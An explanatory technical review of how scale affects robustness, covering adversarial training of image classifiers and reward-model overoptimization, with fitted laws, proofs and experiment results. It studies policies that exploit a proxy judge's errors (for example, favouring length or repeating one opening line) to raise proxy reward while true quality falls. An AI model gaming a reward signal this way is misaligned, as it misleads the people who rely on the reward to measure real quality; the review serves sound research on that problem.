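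Wu and colleagues also varied the weight on the TRADES penalty, which is meant to trade clean accuracy for robustness. With 50 million synthetic images, raising the weight from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.31% to 70.69%. Lowering the weight from 3 to 2 raised clean accuracy by almost a point, to 95.21%, and reduced robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

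### A scaling law with image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model holds first place on the leaderboard, ran the most systematic study of scale. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and repeated this at seven levels of image quality. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so more data usually meant new images.

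The quality measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, using another network's representations of them. A score of 0 means that the statistics match. The seven sets of generated images had scores from 35.54 to 1.65.

Their main formula extends one that researchers use for language models. With N parameters, D training images and an FID of F, it predicts a test loss of

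$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is the loss that remains no matter how large the network and dataset become. Poor images make the second and third terms larger. For perfect images, F is 0 and the formula reduces to $A/N^{\alpha}+B/D^{\beta}+E$.

To fit the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues first estimated A, B, E, α and β from 40 runs on the best images. They then held those values fixed and estimated the two quality exponents from three poorer sets. The fitted formula predicted the losses on two sets left out of the fit. It fitted the worst set badly, so they built a more complicated formula that covers all seven sets and led to similar conclusions.

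The best way to divide extra compute between a larger network and more images depends on image quality. According to a simpler analysis of the training curves, a developer with good images and 100 times as much compute should make the network about 13 times larger and use about 7 times as many images. With the worst images, the network should be about 29 times larger and the dataset only 3.5 times larger. For good images, the fitted formula gives a split even closer to equal.

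By this standard, earlier record holders were too large for their datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same compute as the 2023 record holder, which has 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one, with nearly the same clean accuracy. Their largest run produced the 2024 record holder and took just over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

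The formula also predicts that a loss of 0.48 would remain even with perfect images and unlimited parameters and data. Based on how loss relates to accuracy in the networks Bartoldson and colleagues trained, that corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, which they also take as roughly human performance. Getting close to this limit would require about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times what their best model used. This would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

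The exact figure deserves little weight because it extends a curve across nine orders of magnitude, far more than the training runs covered. It also assumes the same network family and training method throughout, and the transformer in the first table already belongs to a different family. It is safer to conclude that returns to scale under current methods are small and diminishing.

The law is also limited as evidence about a tradeoff because it predicts the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images in one number. That number can fall because clean accuracy improves, because the gap between clean and attacked performance shrinks, or both. The law therefore forecasts robustness without separately forecasting how much clean accuracy is lost to gain it.

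### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A ceiling of 90% could mean that the formula is wrong, that the training method is inadequate, or that some of the test can't be passed. To investigate the last possibility, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals, and each did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions.

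They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters named its labelled class, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images failed this test. In 39% of these, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network because the attack had made the image look like a different animal or vehicle. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

About 28% of the model's failures were on invalid images, whose official labels no longer fitted. A classifier that recognized every valid image and failed on all the invalid ones would score 92.7%, and the missing 7.3 points would count as a lack of robustness. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49%, so most of its errors are still real.

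The human comparison is weaker evidence. People's average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau, if they classified correctly all 7,371 images on which the model succeeded. But the raters never saw those images, and the attack targeted the network rather than the raters. On the valid images alone, the human figure rises to 96.46%, partly because the raters' own mistakes determine which images to remove. The raters were also few and worked on the project. Independent raters might well count 500 invalid images or 1,000. It is hard to believe that the number is close to zero, because in some examples a horse has plainly turned into something else.

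This casts doubt on the usual assumption that changes of up to 8/255 leave the label intact. Yang and colleagues found that photographs of different classes in the dataset are always much further apart than that, but an attacker can create an image that looks like a deer without coming near any actual photograph of a deer.

Invalid images become more of a problem as classifiers improve. Changes that look like faint noise can fool an ordinary network, but an attack on a robust one often has to alter what the picture seems to show. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more easily fooled by images designed to fool a robust network. Their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also produce invalid images. Adversarial training then teaches the network to answer "horse" where a person would see something else, which could harm clean accuracy as well.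 Developers of a reward judge face the same problem when an attack also fools the gold standard.

### ImageNet and web-scale training

The same approach has also worked at a much larger scale than CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes of tiny images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned web images, and then on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

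Training mostly at low resolution reduced the compute needed. The networks first trained on 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, about a seventh of the pixels in a standard 224 by 224 image. They then trained on 38.4 million samples at the standard size and 6.4 million at a larger one. The attacks used in training had only two or three steps, compared with ten in most CIFAR-10 work.

The largest network reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy, and Wang and colleagues report that it beat the previous record by 11.4 points. No single step in the CIFAR-10 table since 2017 was as large. The 12.9-point gap between clean and robust accuracy is not comparable with the 20-point gap on CIFAR-10, because the usual ImageNet test allows the attacker only half as large a change, 4/255. The next smaller network had the same clean accuracy and 69.8% robust accuracy, so the last increase in size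 improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy.

Robustness at this scale still depends on the kind of attack. The same network keeps 70.4% accuracy when the limit is on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, but only 46.7% when it is on the sum of the pixel changes.

Design choices matter at any scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared architectures and found that small changes significantly affected robustness. The most notable change was replacing a transformer's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. Part of the apparent benefit of scale in a leaderboard may therefore come from similar design choices that developers made while scaling up.

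More recent work applies adversarial training to models that combine images and text. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses it twice, first while a model learns to match images with captions and again while a language model learns to follow instructions about images. The paper reports the best robustness to date for such models, with little loss of general usefulness.

Developers can also use extra compute when a model answers rather than when it trains. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this against attacks on the images given to such models. Extra compute did little for a model whose image component had received only light adversarial training. It helped notably with a lower limit of 16/255 on the attacker's changes to the image, and at that limit even models without any adversarial training benefited. The paper suggests that extra compute helps when the attacked image is still close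 to what the model saw in training. If so, the benefit depends on both the model's training and the attacker's limit, and a stronger attacker can eliminate it.

### Larger models without robustness training

Scale might also make models more robust without any training against attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are altered.

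They summarize the trends as a reduction of 3.2% for ten times as much data and of 13.4% for ten times as many parameters. These are percentage points, as the fitted equations make clear:

$$\text{success rate (\%)}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{images})$$

$$\text{success rate (\%)}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

A tenfold increase adds 1 to the logarithm, so it lowers the rate by 3.16 percentage points in the first equation and 13.39 in the second. The second equation gives a rate of 34.1% for a model with 100 million parameters and 20.7% for one with a billion. A relative reduction of 13.4% would give 29.5% for the larger model.

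The two equations can't just be added, because larger models are usually trained on larger datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors at once, the effect of size stayed almost the same, at 12.53 points, but the effect of data fell to 0.46. Across the full range of dataset sizes, which vary by a factor of more than 18,000, the effect of data is about 2 points.

The joint fit doesn't show that data is unimportant, because it mixes the quantity of data with its quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues had kept separate. The largest datasets were collected from the web with little selection, while DINOv2, the most robust family in the study, was trained on 142 million carefully chosen images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many. Among models with the same architecture in CLIP, a family trained on captioned images, more data almost always helped.

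Zimmerli and colleagues also use "attack" in a weaker sense. They changed colours at random, laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over the pictures, and used existing collections of blurred, corrupted or artistically rendered images. They set no limit on the size of a change, but they didn't search for changes that would fool a particular model. An ordinary network can do reasonably well on such a test and still have no resistance to an attack that searches. The ordinary classifier on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of zero. Zimmerli and colleagues propose gradient-based attacks, which do search, as the next test of whether the trends hold. Training a policy also involves a search, so their result is a poor guide to what a larger judge can withstand.

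They also trained three smaller networks on images with the geometric patterns. The networks became robust to patterns of new shapes, but patterns in new colours still caused errors. The altered pictures remained valid in this case, since six people classified more than 93% of them correctly even at the heaviest setting.

### Rising accuracy, an unsteady gap and a smaller cost

There is strong evidence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that scale raises robust accuracy, at least when models are adversarially trained and the limit on the attacker's perturbations stays fixed.

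The clean–robust gap is a less dependable measure. It halved on CIFAR-10, but the best transformer has a slightly larger gap than the 2024 model because its clean accuracy improved more than its robust accuracy. The problem is clearer on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The top entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, a gap of 32.6 points. Wu and colleagues report 82.45% and 44.07%, a gap of 38.4 points, but a developer would surely prefer their model because both accuracies are higher.

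The accuracy lost to robustness, measured against the best ordinary classifier, has fallen from 12.4 points to 3.7. The loss is smaller between networks of the same architecture. The ordinary classifier on RobustBench has 36 million parameters, and adversarially trained networks of the same design were 5.1 points less accurate in 2019 and 2.3 points less accurate in 2023. Another network of this design, trained with 10 million synthetic images, is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary one, but its robust accuracy of 63.89% is about 3 points lower than the 2023 network's.

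Even these comparisons understate the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models, because the robust models had millions of additional images and the ordinary network had none. The 2023 gap would be about 4 points instead of 2.3 if measured against Raghunathan and colleagues' ordinary network, which reached 96.4% with more images. Their experiment, which gave both networks the same additional images, is still the clearest evidence that the gap shrinks.

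The results from image classifiers therefore support the strict claim that the tradeoff shrinks, but mainly for more and better data. The evidence for model size is indirect. Larger robust networks have higher clean accuracy, but larger ordinary networks usually do too, and the leaderboard doesn't pair each large robust network with an ordinary one trained on the same images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks can't get much more accurate, so larger robust networks almost have to narrow the gap. That may not be true for reward judges.

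## Larger reward models under optimization

A larger reward model usually lets a policy improve further before its answers start to get worse. Gao and colleagues first measured this systematically in 2022, and most later experiments have found the same. But none of these experiments used reward models trained for robustness, so they show how robustness changes with size but not how much accuracy a model loses when it is made more robust.

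### Small judges imitating a larger one

The gold standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters answered a broad range of written instructions. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold model labeled the one it scored higher as better, so the labels had no noise. Gao and colleagues trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and used the other 10,000 to measure validation loss, a judge's average loss on comparisons outside its training set.

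The policy was then optimized against each judge, using best-of-n in some runs and reinforcement learning in others, without a divergence penalty. Gold rewards are scaled so that the starting policy's answers average 0 and one unit is one standard deviation of gold scores.

One of the questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a judge with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for individual questions fluctuate like this, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

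### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. In best-of-n, the average gold reward R follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

and in reinforcement learning it follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The values of α and β depend on both the method and the judge. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise.

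Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using runs with up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the data they later collected up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They tried several formulas and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best, although it can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

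$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. At the peak, α − β log d must therefore equal β, which gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta d^*$$

The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted peaks gives α/(2β) as the highest gold score in best-of-n, but α/(2β) is the distance at which that score occurs.

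In a best-of-n example with invented values, two judges have α = 0.6, but β is 0.15 for the smaller judge and 0.075 for the larger one. Halving β moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 4, or from 4 nats to 16, and doubles its height.

| Divergence (nats) | Samples per prompt | Gold reward, β = 0.15 | Gold reward, β = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 0.60 (peak) | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
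| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.20 (peak) |

At 16 nats, the policy with the smaller judge has lost all its gains, while the policy with the larger judge is at its best. Few people would optimize that far, though, because the last 0.05 of reward takes 400 times as many samples. A moderately better judge can therefore keep best-of-n from ever reaching overoptimization in practice.

Reinforcement learning can optimize much further than best-of-n, and the position of its peak depends even more on β because β appears in an exponent. With α = 1, lowering β by 10%, from 0.5 to 0.45, moves the peak from 7.4 to 11.5 nats, a 56% increase. The same 10% cut moves the best-of-n peak by only 23%. Peak gold reward rises by 11 or 12% in both cases.

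### How the curves change with judge size

With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the judge's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all the judges, and β fell as the judges got larger.

Because β falls in a straight line against the logarithm of size, each tenfold increase in size lowers β by about the same amount. If that amount is 0.025 in the illustration above and α doesn't change, three tenfold increases halve β and raise peak gold reward from 0.60 to 0.72, 0.90 and then 1.20. Three more would bring β to zero, and the formula would then predict that gold reward never peaks. That is hard to believe of a judge that still makes mistakes, so the trend probably flattens somewhere above 3 billion parameters, the size of the largest judge in the experiment.

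In the reinforcement learning formula, log d is zero at d = 1, so R = α. Since α is the same for all judge sizes, small and large judges should produce the same gold reward at a divergence of one nat, with larger judges producing more only at greater divergences. The formula is least reliable at such short distances, but it suggests that a bigger judge is useful mainly because a policy can train against it for longer.

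Gao and colleagues link α and β to two different kinds of error. In the simplest model, the judge's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise, and the gold reward rises by only a fraction of the rise in proxy reward:

$$\frac{\text{variance of gold scores}}{\text{variance of gold scores}+\text{variance of noise}}$$

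If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. It stays constant as optimization continues, so this kind of noise can make gold reward rise more slowly but can't make it fall.

A fall requires errors that get worse as answers become less like those the judge was trained on. For example, a judge that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep doing so at lengths where that rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to errors of this second kind, and they interpret its decline in larger judges as "smooth improvements in model robustness". This interpretation is plausible and roughly separates accuracy on ordinary answers from robustness. But β is a coefficient in a fitted curve, and nobody checked which kind of error the judges' individual mistakes were.

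Unlike a better judge, a penalty on divergence did not measurably improve the gold reward that the policy reached at a given divergence. It raised only the proxy reward, so it had much the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### More comparisons and equal validation loss

Judges of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 (log 2). Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, while 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and did not improve gold reward, so the judges needed more distinct comparisons, not just more training.

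Beyond that threshold, all the judges improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger judges didn't need noticeably less data to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that some of their internal findings contradict this. In a judge with 12 million parameters, more data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization. But α and β varied less regularly with data than with size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* later proposed an explicit law for data.

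Size and data may matter only because they lower validation loss. Gao and colleagues suspected that two judges with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They compared the validation losses of many judges with the gold reward at best-of-1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this. If they are right, anything that makes an ordinary judge more accurate also makes it more robust.

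Ordinary image classifiers, by contrast, can be highly accurate and still have no resistance to attack. One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-n is a much milder attack. It chooses among answers that the policy might have given anyway, whereas an image attacker computes the most harmful change to every pixel. A judge that looks robust against a thousand ordinary samples could still fail against an attacker that constructs answers to fool it.

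The experiments don't show how much accuracy a judge loses when it is trained for robustness. Accuracy and robustness both rose with size, but no judge had a robustly trained counterpart to compare it with. The loss could be three points at every size, for example, or it could grow with size, because the published curves would look the same in either case.

### The limits of an artificial gold standard

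The largest judge had half as many parameters as the gold model and belonged to the same GPT-3 family. Larger judges may therefore have improved partly because they were more similar to the network they were imitating. A judge as large as the gold model could in principle copy it exactly, including its errors, and β would then be zero. There is no guarantee that a judge of any size could copy human preferences exactly.

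The gold model also inherits any bias in its annotators' choices, so a policy that exploits the bias will seem to improve. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They saw visually similar results in a second setting, based on question answering with a web browser, but both settings used models that are small by current standards. They tried only two policy sizes, which peaked at almost the same divergence, and they analysed repeated retraining of the judge only in theory.

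### Replications with other models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their judges had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the data, because human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75% of pairs. Larger judges and more comparisons again improved the final gold reward.

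Coste and colleagues also got this improvement without a larger judge, by using an ensemble of five judges trained on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With 44-million-parameter judges and noisy labels, this raised final gold reward in best-of-n by up to about 75%, and gold reward no longer fell as the number of samples increased, up to the 12,500 they tested. The ensemble still helped when each judge had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy. Much of a judge's exploitable error must therefore come from random variation in training that differs between seeds, and a larger judge still has some of this error.

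In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran a different kind of replication, using three methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate judge. The policy contains an implicit judge, whose reward for an answer depends on how much more likely training has made that answer. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the penalty on divergence. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

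Win rates rose and then fell as the models diverged further from their starting points. With weak penalties, they often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Under the same penalty, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point and overoptimized almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization, and its win rate declined little or not at all under one of the three methods.

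The law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. *RePO* (2025) also reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits well when d is replaced with the average difference in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers. A two-parameter curve that rises and falls can evidently describe many kinds of overoptimization, so a good fit is only weak evidence about the cause.

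Rafailov and colleagues' results on size are hard to apply to judges because the judge and the policy are the same network and grow together. Their test of how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward is more specific to the judge. Length explained much more of that reward in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. This fits the idea that a judge with more capacity relies less on easy cues, although length also explained more when the penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

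One study found little support for the idea that equally accurate judges are equally robust. Among models of the same size, the implicit judge's accuracy on comparisons had no discernible relation to the policy's quality. One method showed a weak positive relation overall, but only because larger models were better at both.

### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

The largest recent test across judge sizes gives the clearest evidence that a judge can be accurate without being robust. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to read two stories and name the better one. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, ranked by readers' votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and learned from the gold model's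 choices. During its own training, a policy wrote two stories for each prompt and learned to favour the one the judge preferred.

They rated the policies by Elo, the system used for chess players, with the gold model deciding each match. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of matches. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, judges that answered immediately produced higher peak ratings as they grew:

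| Judge size | Peak gold Elo of the policy |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1488 |
| 8 billion | 1549 |
| 14 billion | 1719 |

The gains continued after the judge became larger than the policy. In a fit across all the immediate-answer runs, each doubling of judge size went with an increase of about 136 points. Raychev and colleagues offer this fit only as a summary of their data.

These numbers are stronger evidence that larger reward models help than that they are more robust. The main runs lasted about 460 steps, and the three policies in the table had their highest ratings at step 420 or later. Their gold ratings might have kept rising in longer runs, so the "peaks" may partly reflect how quickly each policy improved rather than how much optimization its judge could withstand.

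Raychev and colleagues also trained judges that write out their reasoning before choosing. At every size, these judges were more accurate on ordinary pairs than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight comparisons with matched judge and policy sizes, the policy trained with the immediate-answer judge reached a higher peak. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more between their peak and the end of the run, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for policies trained with immediate-answer judges.

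If larger judges escaped this conflict, the advantage of the less accurate type should shrink with size. For the policy with 4 billion parameters, it shows no sign of doing so:

| Judge size | Lead of the immediate-answer judge in peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
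| 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |

The intervals are wide, and they don't include variation from retraining the models. The judges that answer immediately were also trained with supervised learning and the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show that the reasoning itself made the judges easier to exploit.

Another experiment removes that difference by comparing versions of one reasoning judge from several stages of training. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Choosing it would have meant giving up 3.1 points of accuracy. That resembles a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, even though nobody had trained the judge to be robust. The result also counts against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that judges with equal validation loss are equally robust, though it comes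 from a single experiment that measured accuracy instead of loss.

The gold model is again a weak point. It belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges and answers immediately, so it may share preferences with the immediate-answer judges that people don't have. When Raychev and colleagues had a much larger model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two types of policy, it chose the immediate-answer story 42 times, which is close to even. Stories could also get high gold ratings without being varied. With a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories from the immediate-answer run's best stage began with the same line.

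## How much optimization a preference dataset can support

More comparisons also help a judge of fixed size withstand optimization, although Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a policy that diverges by K nats from its starting point, the highest achievable gold reward grows roughly as

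$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

Optimization limits the reward until K exceeds log M, so more data adds little below that threshold, and above it the comparisons become the limit. Large increases in data produce small increases in reward because M appears inside both a logarithm and a square root.

### Two ceilings on gold reward

The theory starts from a large pool of possible answers. The gold reward of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant. Someone chooses M pairs of answers in advance, without knowing any rewards or which prompt will come up, and records the better answer in each pair. The starting policy knows nothing about rewards, so its answers average μ. The optimized policy sees the comparisons and picks a relevant answer. Its gain Δ, the average gold reward minus μ,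 satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives one ceiling from the divergence and another from the data. For the divergence, let R be the gold reward of the chosen answer. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Take f = t(R − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy R is normal, so the average of $e^f$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The inequality becomes tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

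$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Intuitively, an answer x standard deviations above average has a probability of about $e^{-x^2/2}$ under the starting policy, and K nats are enough to make an event of probability $e^{-K}$ likely. The policy can therefore reach answers about √(2K) standard deviations above average.

The data ceiling depends on how many answers the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Any other answer has an expected reward of μ, whatever the comparisons show, so choosing it gains nothing on average. The policy can't do better than someone who knows the exact reward of every compared answer and picks the best relevant one, or picks an uncompared answer if the relevant compared answers all have rewards below μ.

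Let Z be that person's gain. On average, at most 2pM compared answers are relevant. Since Z is either zero or the gain from one of them, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the relevant compared answers. The average of that sum is at most 2pM times $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most (1 + 2pM)$e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. It is also at least $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$, because the exponential function curves upwards. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

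$$\Delta\le\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the earlier expression with K replaced by log(1 + 2pM), so the best t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The same ceiling holds for noisy labels, since the argument already assumes the exact rewards are known.

If 1% of the pool is relevant to each prompt, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. Increasing the data a hundredfold, to 10 million comparisons, raises that limit to 4.9.

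Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had already noticed in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward rose almost linearly with √K for much of training, and they guessed that the line might be an upper bound. The first half of the proof establishes a bound of that form for normally distributed rewards.

To show that a policy can get close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues select √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which takes about M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. A policy with a budget of K nats can then take the best of about $e^K$ ranked answers. With 300,000 comparisons, this design gives a ranking of 774 answers, while the ceiling allows up to 600,000. The difference in reward is much smaller, at most a factor of about √2 when the dataset is large, because the logarithm of a square root is half the original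 logarithm. With noisy labels, ranking the answers by their share of wins works almost as well once there are enough answers.

In this construction, the judge scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's average score therefore equals its average gold reward, and a larger budget can't lower either. So the law describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it, which comes from errors that this ideal judge doesn't make.

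### The test with trained judges

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. The team increased M, the number of pairs, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts while keeping 300 pairs for each. Each judge then picked the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and the team recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

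In the main experiment, with the smallest judge and exact labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward (R²), compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M but hardly distinguish √log M from log M.

The experimenters repeated the fits with exponential tilting, which gives high-scoring answers more weight instead of picking a single winner. It imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. For the noisy labels, they drew each preference at random, with probabilities set by the difference in gold scores, which changed about a third of the labels.

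| Judge size | Labels | R² with √log M | R² with log M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 |

The advantage of √log M is larger for the 4-billion-parameter judge. When the labels were exact, statistical tests favoured √log M over log M for both larger judges, but not for the smallest. The near tie is expected, because if the two curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise.

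The cap on n may also bias the results toward √log M. At 8,192 samples, the divergence is only about 8 nats. If gold reward was still rising at that point for the judges with the most data, the experiment underestimated their peaks, which would bend the curve toward √log M.

The assumption of independent rewards is a more basic weakness of the theory. Taken literally, it implies that a judge learns nothing about an answer that nobody has compared. None of the answers to the 128 test prompts had appeared in a comparison, so the judges should have gained nothing. They did gain, because real judges generalize from one answer to another, which the theory represents only loosely, through p. If gold reward depended on just ten features of an answer, enough comparisons would reveal the weight of each feature. The judge could then rank any number of new answers, and the data ceiling would no longer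 apply. The good fit is therefore evidence about these judges over this range of data, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the same curve continues.

The rewards weren't normally distributed either. For four prompts the experimenters examined, the gold scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The gold scores came from a model rather than people, and nobody trained a policy against the judges.

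### How much data a longer search needs

Raising M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55. Another factor of 500, to 150 million comparisons, raises it to 4.34. The second increase adds 77% as much reward as the first. If reward grew with log M instead, the two increases would add equal amounts, so the choice between the two curves matters fairly little until datasets become far larger than those in the experiment.

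Under this law, more search also requires more data. In best-of-n, K is about log n − 1. To keep K below the data ceiling, log n can't grow faster than log M, so the number of comparisons, M, has to grow at least in proportion to n. When every pair is compared, the policy searches only about √(2M) ranked answers, so M has to grow as n², and taking ten times as many samples per prompt requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

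Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples raises the divergence ceiling modestly, from 3.4 to 4.1 standard deviations, and the policy gets that improvement only if the dataset grows too.

Developers can't use log M directly as a stopping point for reinforcement learning, because it uses many more nats than best-of-n to reach the same reward. A training run may therefore pass log M nats well before it has used up the information in the comparisons.

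### Accuracy on ordinary comparisons

Accuracy on ordinary pairs also grows slowly with data. For judges that learned only from comparisons of helpfulness, Bai and colleagues fitted

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They don't state the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in the paper they write log 64 ≈ 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. On that reading, doubling the data adds about 1.0 percentage point and doubling the judge's size adds 0.5. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite an earlier estimate of 1.1% per doubling for judges of summaries, which agrees well. With a base-10 logarithm, the gain would be less than half a point.

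A developer would need about 200 times as many comparisons, or roughly 17 million, to raise accuracy from 72% to 80% through data alone. That estimate extrapolates from a fit to fewer than 100,000 comparisons, so the true requirement could be quite different. Accuracy may also be a limited measure here, because the researchers and their paid annotators agreed on only about 63% of pairs.

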